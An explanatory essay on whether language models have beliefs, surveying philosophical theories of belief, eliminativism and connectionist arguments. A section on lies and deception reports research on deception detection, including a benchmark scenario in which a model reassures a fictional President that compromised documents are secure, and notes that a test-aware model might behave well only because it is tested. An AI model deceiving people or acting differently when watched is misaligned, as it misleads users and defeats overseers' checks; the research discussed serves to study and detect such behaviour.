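# Do language models have beliefs, or is judgment the better concept?

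## What is a belief, and what in a language model might count as one?

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude a person has when they take something to be true. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples in *Belief* (2006) of believing that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. People say that a model "believes" something when it answers a question, when researchers find a signal for truth in its inner workings, or when further training has changed what it asserts. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the word fits, and about what in the model it would refer to.

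Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France, and it answers Paris. The user then asks it to play a geographer from a world where the capital is Lyon, and in that role it says that Paris has never been a capital. In a separate conversation, someone wants to visit the French parliament and some ministries, and the model suggests a hotel in Paris, though nobody has mentioned the city.

That account already covers everything the model wrote. Adding "and it believes that Paris is the capital of France" is useful only if it adds something to that account. It might help us predict the model's answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, such as where to find the foreign embassies. It might help us sort the answers, so that the hotel counts as evidence of what the model holds true and the geographer's line does not. It might also mean that a single state inside the model causes both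 the plain answer and the hotel.

### The vocabulary of belief

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Belief, hope and doubt are propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a proposition. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. One person may hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while another fears that it does and a third believes it.

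People ordinarily explain and predict what others do by their beliefs, desires and intentions, a practice called folk psychology. *Belief*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025), gives the example of Sydney, who walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was one inside. A belief explains behaviour only in combination with other attitudes. A teetotaller who also believed there was beer in the fridge might stay on the sofa, so no single piece of behaviour is enough to show what someone believes.

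When scientists take up such a state, they treat it as a construct, something they posit and can measure only through its effects. Intelligence is a construct because psychologists infer it from people's answers to test questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's belief the same way, as a hidden quantity that shows up noisily in each of the model's answers and has to be inferred from many of them. Some philosophers think belief is a bad construct even for people.

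Belief also seems to come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Credences can be interpreted as betting prices, so someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed. A high credence may not be enough for belief, though. A person with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the question as open, while believing, with a lower credence, that their son is at school. If that is reasonable, a probability read off a model is not enough to determine what the model believes.

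The distinction between standing and occurrent states also matters a good deal for models. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous all year, even when he is asleep, though the thought rarely crosses his mind. His year-round opinion is a standing belief (many philosophers say "dispositional"). The thought he has when he sees a plaid tie is an occurrent state, one that is active at a given moment. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests calling the occurrent state a judgment and keeping "belief" for the standing one.

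### Three theories in outline

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Representationalists hold that to believe that Paris is the capital of France is to have an internal representation with that content that plays the right role. The representation has to be available for reasoning and planning, since a person can also represent something merely to imagine it. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), which defends a rival theory, concedes that representationalism is probably dominant in recent academic philosophy.

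Dispositionalism, the rival view, holds that internal structure matters only through what it produces. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and react as if it were true, for example by assenting to it, relying on it when making plans, and being surprised if it turns out false. Many dispositionalists also count private reactions, such as silently saying it to oneself.

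Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best help an observer make sense of its behaviour as rational. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who gave the view its best-known form, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would therefore have beliefs. He also accepted that two incompatible sets of beliefs may fit the behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which set the system really has.

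### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is to say a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

During pretraining, an automatic procedure runs through an internet-sized collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Given "To be or not to", the trained network might put most of its probability on "be". Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

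Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, to make helpful, honest and harmless answers more likely. The developers of the most capable models also train them to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, usually by practice on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot believe anything because it only predicts tokens. They object that the objective used to train a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. This leaves open whether models have beliefs, but it means that finding out requires examining the trained model.

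Once training ends, the weights stay the same in every conversation. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, and they change with each token. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, show how weights and activations work together on the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". At the word "Jordan", the network brings forward information about "Michael" from the previous position, combines the two names, and retrieves the association, stored in the weights, that this person plays basketball. The association now exists as a pattern of activations. A later step carries it to the word "plays", where it makes "basketball" a likely next token. On Chalmers's view, the weights of a neural network would encode standing attitudes, like Harry's opinion, and the activations would encode occurrent ones, like Harry's passing thought.

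A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages and whatever the model has written so far. Apart from the weights, it is the model's only source of information.

Chance also affects a model's answers. The network outputs a set of probabilities, and the surrounding software draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same question can therefore get different answers, and an early draw can affect everything after it, particularly when the model reasons in writing first. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect in two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2. Keeping the weights and the question the same, they had each model reason about a case five separate times (whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf, for instance), then asked several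 times for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written.

A language model's written reasoning is not a record of what the network computes. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the reasoning can have surprisingly little connection to whether the final answer is right.

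Because of results like the one on reasoning, Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model from an instance, which is a model together with the text currently in its context window. One model can run as many instances at once. An instance is also distinct from the hardware it runs on. Beckmann and Butlin point out that successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles several conversations in parallel. They call the model as it runs in one conversation a "virtual instance" to mark this distinction.

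### Four candidates

In the Paris case, the belief might be a pattern in the weights, a pattern of activations, a stable tendency to give the same answer, or a state of the character the model is playing.

Something in a model's weights makes the model answer "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France. It is present during and between conversations, so it is the closest thing in a model to Harry's opinion of plaid ties. But weights produce nothing without a text to work on, and the same weights produced both the plain answer and the geographer's denial.

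A pattern of activations occurs in one instance of a model at one point in a text. Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations. If a belief is a pattern of this kind, it comes and goes, and two instances of the same model can believe different things, so it seems more like a judgment than a standing belief.

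Another candidate for the belief is the model's tendency to answer "Paris" whether users ask in English or in French, in a quiz or while booking a hotel. Such a tendency need not correspond to any single stored item. Dennett gives the example of a chess program that brings its queen out early in almost every game because of its many specific strategies, although no line of the program contains that instruction. Anyone who identifies the belief with the tendency has to decide what range of situations it must cover, including whether the geographer's answer is an exception to the tendency or falls outside it.

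The remaining candidate for what holds the belief is a character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A person chatting with the model is then talking to something roughly like a character in a story. On this view, the Assistant believes that Paris is the capital, and the geographer is a different character with his own opinions.

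Whether a character can have opinions is disputed. Keeling and Street (2026) address the question in response to a position they call illusionism, which holds that these characters are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by using the term "quasi-belief" for a state that plays the predictive role of a belief, whether or not it is a real one. He attributes quasi-beliefs to virtual entities, each tied to the thread of a conversation.

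The candidates overlap, because a stable tendency must have some basis in the weights and can only appear through activations. In ordinary use, they usually imply the same belief about Paris. We need to choose among them when they imply different beliefs, as they do once the geographer starts talking.

### Lies, deception and flattery

Safety researchers have a practical reason to care whether models have beliefs. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Sycophancy, in the sense that most worries people, is telling users what they want to hear when the model "knows" better. Each depends on a gap between what the speaker says and believes. Without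 some account of belief, nobody can tell a lie from a mistake. For example, a model whose training data stops before an election may name the wrong president without lying.

Sycophancy is the easiest of these to handle without settling any question about belief because, as Smith and colleagues observe, researchers can readily measure it from behaviour and train against it. Strategic deception is harder, since a model that is aware it is being tested might behave well because of the test.

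Role-play shows how much depends on what we count as a model's belief. Smith and colleagues looked at a scenario from MASK, a benchmark that measures how readily models lie, in which the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent with a security incident to hide from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all the documents were secure. MASK would score that as dishonest. But the model had also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was treating the prompt as a fiction-writing exercise. In scenarios from MASK, models almost always returned to their usual identity when told they could stop role-playing.

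The result was different when the same researchers told Gemini, in its instructions, that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini maintained this under questioning and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so that "I am Qwen" was an honest error.

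That verdict fits their working definition, under which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it predicts the system's behaviour. It fits much less well with the view that beliefs are located in the weights. The instruction changed no weights, so whatever Gemini had learned in training about being Gemini was still there, and every "I am Qwen" output contradicted it.

People will disagree about the geographer's denial in the same way. If the belief is in the weights, the model wrote something it believes to be false, but if the belief is the character's, the geographer may be sincere. Someone who identifies beliefs with stable tendencies will want to see what the model answers after the game ends, and someone who identifies them with activations will need to examine those before judging.

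## Why have some philosophers wanted to drop belief from the science of the mind?

Philosophers disagreed about whether people have beliefs long before anyone asked whether chatbots do. Eliminativism is the view that a category such as belief refers to nothing real, or has no place in a mature science. It was most prominent in the 1980s. Hardly anyone now defends its most radical form, but some of the arguments for it still trouble people who are sure beliefs exist.

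Eliminativists have drawn three conclusions about belief, and an argument for one may give little support to the others. The most radical is that beliefs don't exist, just as demons don't. People once blamed demons for some bizarre behaviour, but modern accounts of schizophrenia and Tourette's syndrome include nothing enough like a demon to be called one.

A milder conclusion is that beliefs exist but make a poor scientific category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* compares them to weeds. A dandelion in a lawn is real, but botanists have no theory of weeds, because whether a plant is a weed depends on the gardener. The entry argues that this view isn't strictly eliminativism, since it doesn't deny that beliefs exist.

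One can also conclude that "belief" covers several kinds of state, which scientists should study under separate names. Psychologists have done this with memory, and now describe many of their findings using narrower terms such as "working memory" and "episodic memory". They still use the word "memory", so scientists can split a category without dropping its name.

### Folk psychology as a failing theory

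The best-known case for the radical conclusion comes from Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He starts from the claim that folk psychology is a theory. When we explain Sydney's trip to the fridge by saying that she wanted a beer and thought there was one inside, we rely on a rough law about what people with such wants and thoughts tend to do. Churchland wrote out several of these laws and set them beside laws of physics. In plain words, two of them are:

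- If a net force f acts on a body of mass m, the body accelerates at f/m.
- If a person believes p, and also believes that p implies q, the person will believe q, barring confusion or distraction.

The law about belief should hold whichever propositions we put for p and q, just as the law of motion holds whichever numbers we put for f and m. On this view, we posit beliefs because the laws that mention them help explain what people do. If beliefs are the posits of a theory, they could turn out not to exist, like the crystal spheres that astronomers once thought carried the stars. Feeling certain that we have beliefs doesn't show that they exist, since people once felt just as certain that they could see the heavens turning.

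Churchland then argued that the theory is a poor one because it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, or how someone runs to the right spot to catch a fly ball. It is especially poor at explaining learning, which it treats as acquiring and storing beliefs. Infants have to learn how to form and manage beliefs, and they can't do that by managing beliefs, because they don't yet have that ability.

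The theory has also hardly improved. People once used it to explain the wind, the moon and the sea, but now they apply it only to humans and the higher animals. Churchland thought we are scarcely better at explaining even their behaviour with it than Sophocles was.

Finally, he complained that folk psychology doesn't connect with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of how human beings work, and he saw no sign that beliefs would fit into it. He imagined a future neuroscience in which brain states are like solids in four or five dimensions, and a sentence that someone sincerely asserts is a one-dimensional shadow of such a solid. A list of a person's beliefs would then capture only a little of what was going on in their head. He concluded only that folk psychology was a serious candidate for elimination.

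The list of unexplained phenomena is the weakest part of this case. A theory can be incomplete without being false, as Horgan and Woodward point out in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay* (1985). They also reject the charge of stagnation, arguing that folk psychology has inspired productive research in scientific psychology.

The mismatch with neuroscience is harder to assess. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes in turn. They think we shouldn't expect to find beliefs by examining neurons, just as we wouldn't expect to find a program's data structures by examining a computer's wiring. Churchland answered with a parody. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and able to melt. A stubborn alchemist could have redefined "ensouled by mercury" as whatever state makes a substance shine and melt, and then dismissed modern chemistry as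 working at the wrong level. The parody works against anyone who thinks a functional definition is enough to save a concept. It doesn't show that belief is as useless as the spirit of mercury, because that depends on how well explanations in terms of belief work.

Everyday predictions based on people's beliefs and desires often work very well. Churchland himself called ordinary people's success at predicting one another remarkable. If a friend agrees on Monday to meet you at the station at noon on Friday, you can predict where she will be then without knowing anything about her brain. Defenders of folk psychology argue that the best explanation for this success is that the theory is roughly true. Eliminativists reply that false theories can also seem successful, since people tend to overlook their failures. Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston,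 which seemed to explain why ash weighs less than wood, but not why metals get heavier when they burn. The reply weakens the argument from success, but eliminativists still have to explain why folk psychology predicts as well as it does, and they have no rival theory to replace it.

A common objection is that eliminativists refute themselves. To assert something is to express a belief, so anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs must have at least one. Paul Churchland replied that this assumes the account of assertion he was asking people to give up. He borrowed an analogy from Patricia Churchland, in which a seventeenth-century critic addresses someone who denies that there is any vital spirit, the substance that supposedly made things alive. The critic says that if you are right, you have no vital spirit, so you must be dead and your words mean nothing.

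The reply works up to a point, because "there are no beliefs" is not a contradiction. But eliminativists still need to explain, without appealing to belief, what it is to assert something and what makes an assertion meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar exchange about content, which is what a belief or sentence is about. The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued that anyone who denies that beliefs have content must also deny that sentences do, and can then no longer call folk psychology false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey answered that needing a new theory of meaning makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent.

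### Describing what someone else believes

Stephen Stich attacked belief by asking how we decide what someone's belief is about. *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), describes Mrs. T, an elderly woman whose memory was failing. She could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead or what an assassination was. Most people hesitate to say that she believed McKinley was assassinated, even if the mental state that made her say it had been there since she was young. How we describe that state depends on what else she believes.

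His explanation was that we describe other people's beliefs by comparing those people with ourselves. "She believes that McKinley was assassinated" means roughly that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead the speaker to say "McKinley was assassinated". Two states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in the people and things they concern. How much similarity we require, and what kind, depends on the conversation.

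*Belief and Cognitive Science* (Moore, 2021), a doctoral thesis that defends belief, uses examples to show how much context matters when we attribute beliefs. A schoolchild and a physicist can both say that the moon's gravity causes the tides, and we might or might not count them as having the same belief. When sausages are frying, a dog and its owner may both head for the kitchen. If we only want to explain why they went, it seems fair to say that both believe there is food there.

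This matters for science because different observers, or the same observer on different occasions, can describe the same person's mental state differently. A law about everyone who believes p would then have no stable subject matter. The comparison also breaks down for the people least like the observer, such as very young children and people with severe mental illness, whom psychologists particularly want to understand. Stich proposed that cognitive scientists should sort mental states by their syntax, meaning the formal features that determine what they cause, and ignore what the states are about.

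If he was right, belief is a poor scientific category, but it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Physicists don't use chairs as a category, but chairs exist. The argument is also less damaging when experimenters have a lot in common with the people they study and decide in advance what counts as believing something.

Stich, Ramsey and Garon had also argued that certain neural network models of memory are incompatible with the common-sense idea of belief. Stich later came to doubt that there is a clear answer to whether beliefs exist, because he could find no principled rule for how wrong a theory has to be about something before we should conclude that the thing doesn't exist. People still thought light existed after learning that it is electromagnetic radiation, but modern medicine led them to conclude that demons don't exist.

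### When words, feelings and actions disagree

In *The Belief Illusion*, Jenson (2015) makes a more recent and more modest proposal, which is to remove belief from cognitive science but leave everyday talk alone. Jenson's test for whether something is real comes from the history of physics. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of calculating the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, using phenomena as different as Brownian motion, radioactive decay and electrochemistry. They all gave practically the same number, which persuaded sceptics that molecules exist. Jenson calls a thing fragile if independent and apparently reliable ways of measuring it give very different results and nobody can adequately explain away the differences.

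He argues that belief is fragile because we measure it by what people say and what they do, and the two often conflict. He adds that sufficiently fragile things do not exist, so if his argument succeeds, it counts against the existence of beliefs as well as the scientific use of the word.

One of his cases comes from an experiment in which Nemeroff and Rozin (1994) told people that a sweater had belonged to Adolf Hitler. People refused to wear it, even after hearing that someone had washed it thoroughly. A hypothetical participant, Anna, says that evil can't pass from a person into wool, but her skin crawls when the sweater touches her arm, and she won't put it on. Then someone offers her a hundred dollars, and she wears it for a minute, shuddering. Her words suggest that she believes the sweater is harmless, but her feelings suggest that she believes it is contaminated. Her actions suggest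 the second belief when she isn't paid and the first when she is.

Jenson thinks a belief in contamination is a compelling explanation of the refusal, since the sweater doesn't look disgusting. But actions also depend on desires, as the hundred dollars shows. Anna may refuse because she wants to avoid an unpleasant feeling, even though she is quite sure it is only a feeling.

Much of Jenson's evidence comes from the implicit association test, in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Most take longer when African American faces share a key with words such as "joy" than when European American faces do. Jenson quotes a review by Lane and colleagues (2007), which found an average preference for white people over black people of 0.80 standard deviations on this test and 0.31 when people reported their own attitudes. Both averages point in the same direction,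 so they don't support Jenson's description of the conflict over race as the widest possible, although many people who showed a preference on the test reported none. The test may measure how readily people associate faces with words, which may differ from what they take to be true.

Fragility also seems to be an unfair test. As Jenson acknowledges, Campbell and Fiske argued in 1959 that very few of the things social scientists posit give matching results when measured by different methods. Anyone who drops belief for this reason may have to drop much of social science too. Moore rejects the test and thinks we should ask instead whether a concept is still useful in scientific theories.

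### Splitting belief into several states

Cases like Anna's have led some philosophers to propose more than one kind of belief-like state. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, connects such conflicts with the ancient problem of weakness of will and with puzzles about delusion, confabulation and addiction. Tamar Gendler introduced the term "alief" for an inborn or habitual tendency to react in a certain way to how things appear. On her account, aliefs are mostly unconscious and unresponsive to evidence, unlike beliefs. Anna would believe that the sweater is harmless and alieve that it is contaminated.

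Jenson doubts that responsiveness to evidence separates the two so neatly. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and told them, at random, that they had got either 24 or 10 of the 25 right. Those who heard the high score still thought they were better at the task than other people after learning that the scores were invented. Conversely, people can reduce their automatic biases by practising certain habits of thought. Jenson also sees no reason to reserve the word "belief" for Anna's stated opinion when something else determines what she does.

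Jenson suggests distinguishing "automatic" from "control" representations. His example is Sarah, an imaginary admissions officer who has campaigned for civil rights but rejects a disproportionate number of applicants with names such as DeShawn and LaTonya. If an automatic representation is more likely to guide her when she is tired, her decisions should be more biased late in the day. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of such conflicts implies that Sarah half-believes in equality, but that description doesn't predict this pattern. Jenson offers only a sketch, though, and someone who thinks Sarah has two contradictory beliefs could add that tiredness affects which one she acts on.

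People seem to have contradictory beliefs, although Jenson regards such beliefs as a last resort. The philosopher David Lewis reported that he had once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Some representationalists explain this by supposing that people store their beliefs in separate groups and draw on different groups at different times.

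Belief might also divide into states that feed into a person's general reasoning and states that are isolated from it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them, so the measurement doesn't correct whatever estimate the visual system makes. Moore argues that such isolation is a matter of degree, and Anna's case seems to support him. Nothing about the sweater's appearance connects it with Hitler. Her revulsion depends on something an experimenter told her, so it must draw on some of the same information as her considered opinions.

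Jenson expects ordinary people to reject such distinctions and ask what Anna *really* believes, but they may be more flexible. In *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) found that people distinguish between beliefs that aim at accuracy and beliefs that serve other purposes, such as sending a social signal or regulating emotions.

### Research that still relies on belief

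Jenson borrows the philosopher Edouard Machery's test for splitting a category. Scientists should drop a category if they can say a lot about each of its subtypes but very little about the category as a whole. Jenson thinks belief meets this condition, because the only generalisations about all beliefs are the ones that define them, such as that people tend to assert what they believe.

Representationalists have replied with findings from social psychology. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had people do a pointless task, turning knobs a quarter turn at a time, and then asked them to tell the next participants that it was fun. Some were paid twenty dollars to tell this lie and others one dollar. Those paid one dollar later said they liked the task more than those paid twenty did. The usual explanation is that twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie, but people who lied for one dollar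 could not easily reconcile the lie with their belief that they were decent people, and they relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun. The definition of belief doesn't imply that people revise their beliefs in this way, and common sense might suggest that the larger reward would make people like the task more.

In a simpler example, people pick the spades and clubs out of a deck faster than they pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. Representationalists infer that a belief about the task has an internal structure, and that the negations in the second description take time to process.

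These results are a good answer to the charge that folk psychology is stagnant, since psychologists started from the ordinary idea of belief and discovered things that Sophocles did not know. They help less with Anna. Festinger and Carlsmith asked people what they thought of the task, so their experiment can't show whether words and actions reveal the same state.

Moore bases his defence on research with infants. In a typical experiment, an infant watches a woman put a toy in one box and leave. Someone moves the toy to another box while she is away, and researchers look for signs of where the infant expects her to search when she returns. On "rich" accounts, infants represent what the other person believes. On "lean" accounts, they follow rules about behaviour, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. Moore favours the rich accounts because they have led to more fruitful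 research.

He argues that an infant who attributes a belief to someone must itself be in a state that functions as a belief. The attribution alone would not show that beliefs exist, since people also think about ghosts. Psychologists posit such a state to explain what the infant does, though they usually call it something else. He also finds these infant states hard to classify under any of the concepts proposed to replace belief. If the lean accounts are right, this part of his case fails. He accepts that the concept of belief may split into several as the science advances, but argues that nobody should discard it before the replacements are ready.

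### True statements about something that is not a natural kind

Whether Anna believes something may be a separate question from whether belief is a good scientific category. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko treats them as separate in a book discussed in *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a special issue of the journal Studia Semiotyczne. He holds that beliefs exist but are not real. By "real" he means belonging to a natural kind, a category such as gold that reflects how the world is organised, so that what we learn about some members tends to hold for the rest. Chairs exist, but they are not a natural kind. Posłajko thinks that, similarly, it can be true that someone believes something even though beliefs do not form a psychological kind. It is true because of how the person is disposed to think, act and feel.

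Posłajko's position gives eliminativists much of what they wanted from science and avoids the charge of self-refutation, since he can say that he believes it. If he is right that most people take beliefs to be separate items in the head that cause behaviour, it also requires us to change how we think of them. Annemarie Kalis, one of his critics in the issue, doubts that people think this, since someone who says that Mary quit smoking because she believes it is bad for her is not making a metaphysical claim. *How Beliefs are like Colors*, a dissertation with a similar outlook, distinguishes the beliefs that people attribute to one another in daily life from the states that some cognitive scientists posit.

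Other critics think he gives up too much or relies on the wrong test. Piotr Kozak argues that we can hold people to standards of rationality only if their beliefs are distinct states that cause what they do. Witold Hensel objects to framing the dispute in terms of natural kinds. On a strict account, defenders of belief can abandon any law that fails and still insist that "belief" names a natural kind. On a lenient account, even categories that scientists adopt by convention qualify, so passing the test would not show that beliefs are real.

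### Evidence for and against keeping belief

Nobody has a rule for how wrong a concept can be before we should drop it, so experiments are unlikely to show directly whether beliefs exist. It is easier to say what would count for or against keeping belief as a construct.

A construct such as belief should help us predict cases that we did not use to infer it. If all we know is that Anna refused to wear the sweater, "she believes it is contaminated" adds little. It becomes informative if it predicts that she will also refuse to keep the sweater among her own clothes or let a child wear it, and if it does so better than the simpler idea that she dislikes the feeling. We could use Sarah's decisions to compare belief with the concepts proposed to replace it. If separate scores for her automatic and considered responses predicted whom she rejected, and when, much better than a single belief score,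 that would favour splitting the category.

Different measures of the same belief should also agree, or disagree in ways we can explain. The measures have to be independent, since asking the same question twice in slightly different words will produce agreement whatever the question measures. Anna changes her behaviour for a hundred dollars, but this is not evidence against belief, because anyone who thinks actions depend on both beliefs and desires would expect it. Her words and actions would count against belief if they still conflicted after researchers had allowed for what she wanted, how tired she was and whether she was being honest.

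Finally, we need to separate belief from other states, such as desire and disgust. Researchers can test this by changing one thing at a time. Paying Anna should change what she does but not what she thinks about the sweater, while convincing her that it came straight from a shop should change both.

Personality research shows how a psychological construct can fail. Jenson describes Richard Shweder's work on traits such as autonomy and ascendancy, which psychologists measured with both a projective test and a clinical interview. People's scores for two traits measured by the same method typically matched more closely than their scores for one trait measured by both methods, so the scores reflected the method more than the person. Belief would have the same problem if people's answers about what is true matched their answers about what they would like to be true more closely than those answers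 matched their bets.

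## Does the case against belief carry over to trained neural networks?

Anna's sweater and Sarah's admissions decisions are evidence about people, not directly about language models. But one argument for eliminativism starts from how trained networks store information, and language models are trained networks. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) wrote about connectionism, an approach to psychology that models the mind as a network of simple units. The network learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between units.

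They argued only that if a certain kind of network is the right account of human memory, then people have no beliefs. They thought it was too early to tell whether it is the right account. Anyone who finds it absurd that people have no beliefs can use the same conditional to conclude that human memory doesn't work like these networks.

Even if networks gave us a better theory of the mind than folk psychology, we might still conclude that beliefs exist, as we did with light when our theories of it changed, or that they don't, as we did with demons. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that telling these two kinds of case apart is a judgement call. To argue that beliefs don't exist, they had to show that the networks contain nothing like a belief, so they first had to say what beliefs are supposed to be like.

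### Propositional modularity

They attribute to folk psychology three claims about beliefs, which they call propositional modularity. The first is that beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. The second is that beliefs are semantically interpretable, meaning that each is about something and that we use what it is about to predict what people will think and do. The third is that beliefs help cause other beliefs and behaviour.

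For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We easily understand this, even though he could never have had that belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators.

Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some email, which she can do there, and to talk to her research assistant, whom she expects to find there. According to common sense, she may have gone only because she wanted to talk to the assistant, even though she would have gone to send email if the assistant had been away.

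Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We assume that one of these explanations is correct.

The examples of Alice and Clouseau set a harder test than the example of Henry. It must be possible for one belief to stay inactive while a related belief produces the outcome, and there must be a fact about which belief produced it. Older psychological models of memory can pass this test. In a "semantic network" from the 1970s, each remembered proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one node without changing the others, and can check whether a particular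 memory search reached it.

### A network that learned about dogs, cats and fish

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify sixteen propositions as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills". The network had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They encoded each proposition as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 meant "true" and one near 0 meant "false". A standard learning procedure adjusted the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

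If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, such a network has 73 adjustable numbers: a weight for each of its 68 connections and a bias for each of its five hidden and output units. Everything the network learned is in those numbers. Many of them contribute to any one answer, and each affects the answers about many propositions. No part of the network stands for "Dogs have fur" alone. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of that proposition helped to cause a given answer, which is the kind of question we ask about Clouseau's belief about the hotel.

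They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the new proposition would have added a single node. Networks A and B differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. But a connectionist could find no common feature that defines the group. If people are like this, those who believe that dogs have fur are not a psychological kind.

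The comparison between Networks A and B is weaker than it looks because Network B was trained from scratch, rather than by teaching Network A one more proposition. Two networks that start from different random weights can end up differing in many places even if they learn the same list of propositions.

The argument applies only to networks that meet three conditions. First, the network must spread information widely across its connections, with no separate place for each proposition. Second, its hidden units must be "subsymbolic", meaning that no unit or small group of units stands for a particular feature, such as having fur. Third, researchers must propose the network as a model of the mind itself, not of the machinery the mind runs on. The argument therefore does not challenge the view that the brain's network runs a program containing discrete beliefs, much as a computer's circuits run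 a word processor.

Ramsey and colleagues also discussed an objection that has become more important since. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence alone. Perhaps networks also store propositions separately, in a code that nobody has found. They replied that it was up to critics to find such a code, but granted that finding one would seriously undermine their argument.

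Other critics proposed that a belief is a pattern of activation. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and no other proposition produces quite that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these patterns don't last as beliefs do. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one pattern at a time. A *disposition* to produce the pattern does last, but the same connections underlie all of a network's dispositions, and they could not see how one disposition might play a part in an inference while another did not. The objection that patterns don't last counts against treating them as standing beliefs, but not against treating them as occurrent states, which nobody expects to last.

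### Does a cause have to be a separate part?

In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) accepts that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, but denies that the networks violate it. Ramsey and colleagues inferred that because no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, the representation of that proposition causes nothing. This follows only if a cause has to be a separate part. They gave no argument that it does, and a state spread over a whole network can still have effects.

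Egan thinks that even if the theory of networks did not need such states, this would not show that there are no beliefs. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. The gene's complicated chemical structure is unlikely to have any special significance in biochemistry, but nobody concludes that the gene causes nothing. Likewise, a belief could be a discrete cause in folk psychology without being a discrete item in the science one level down.

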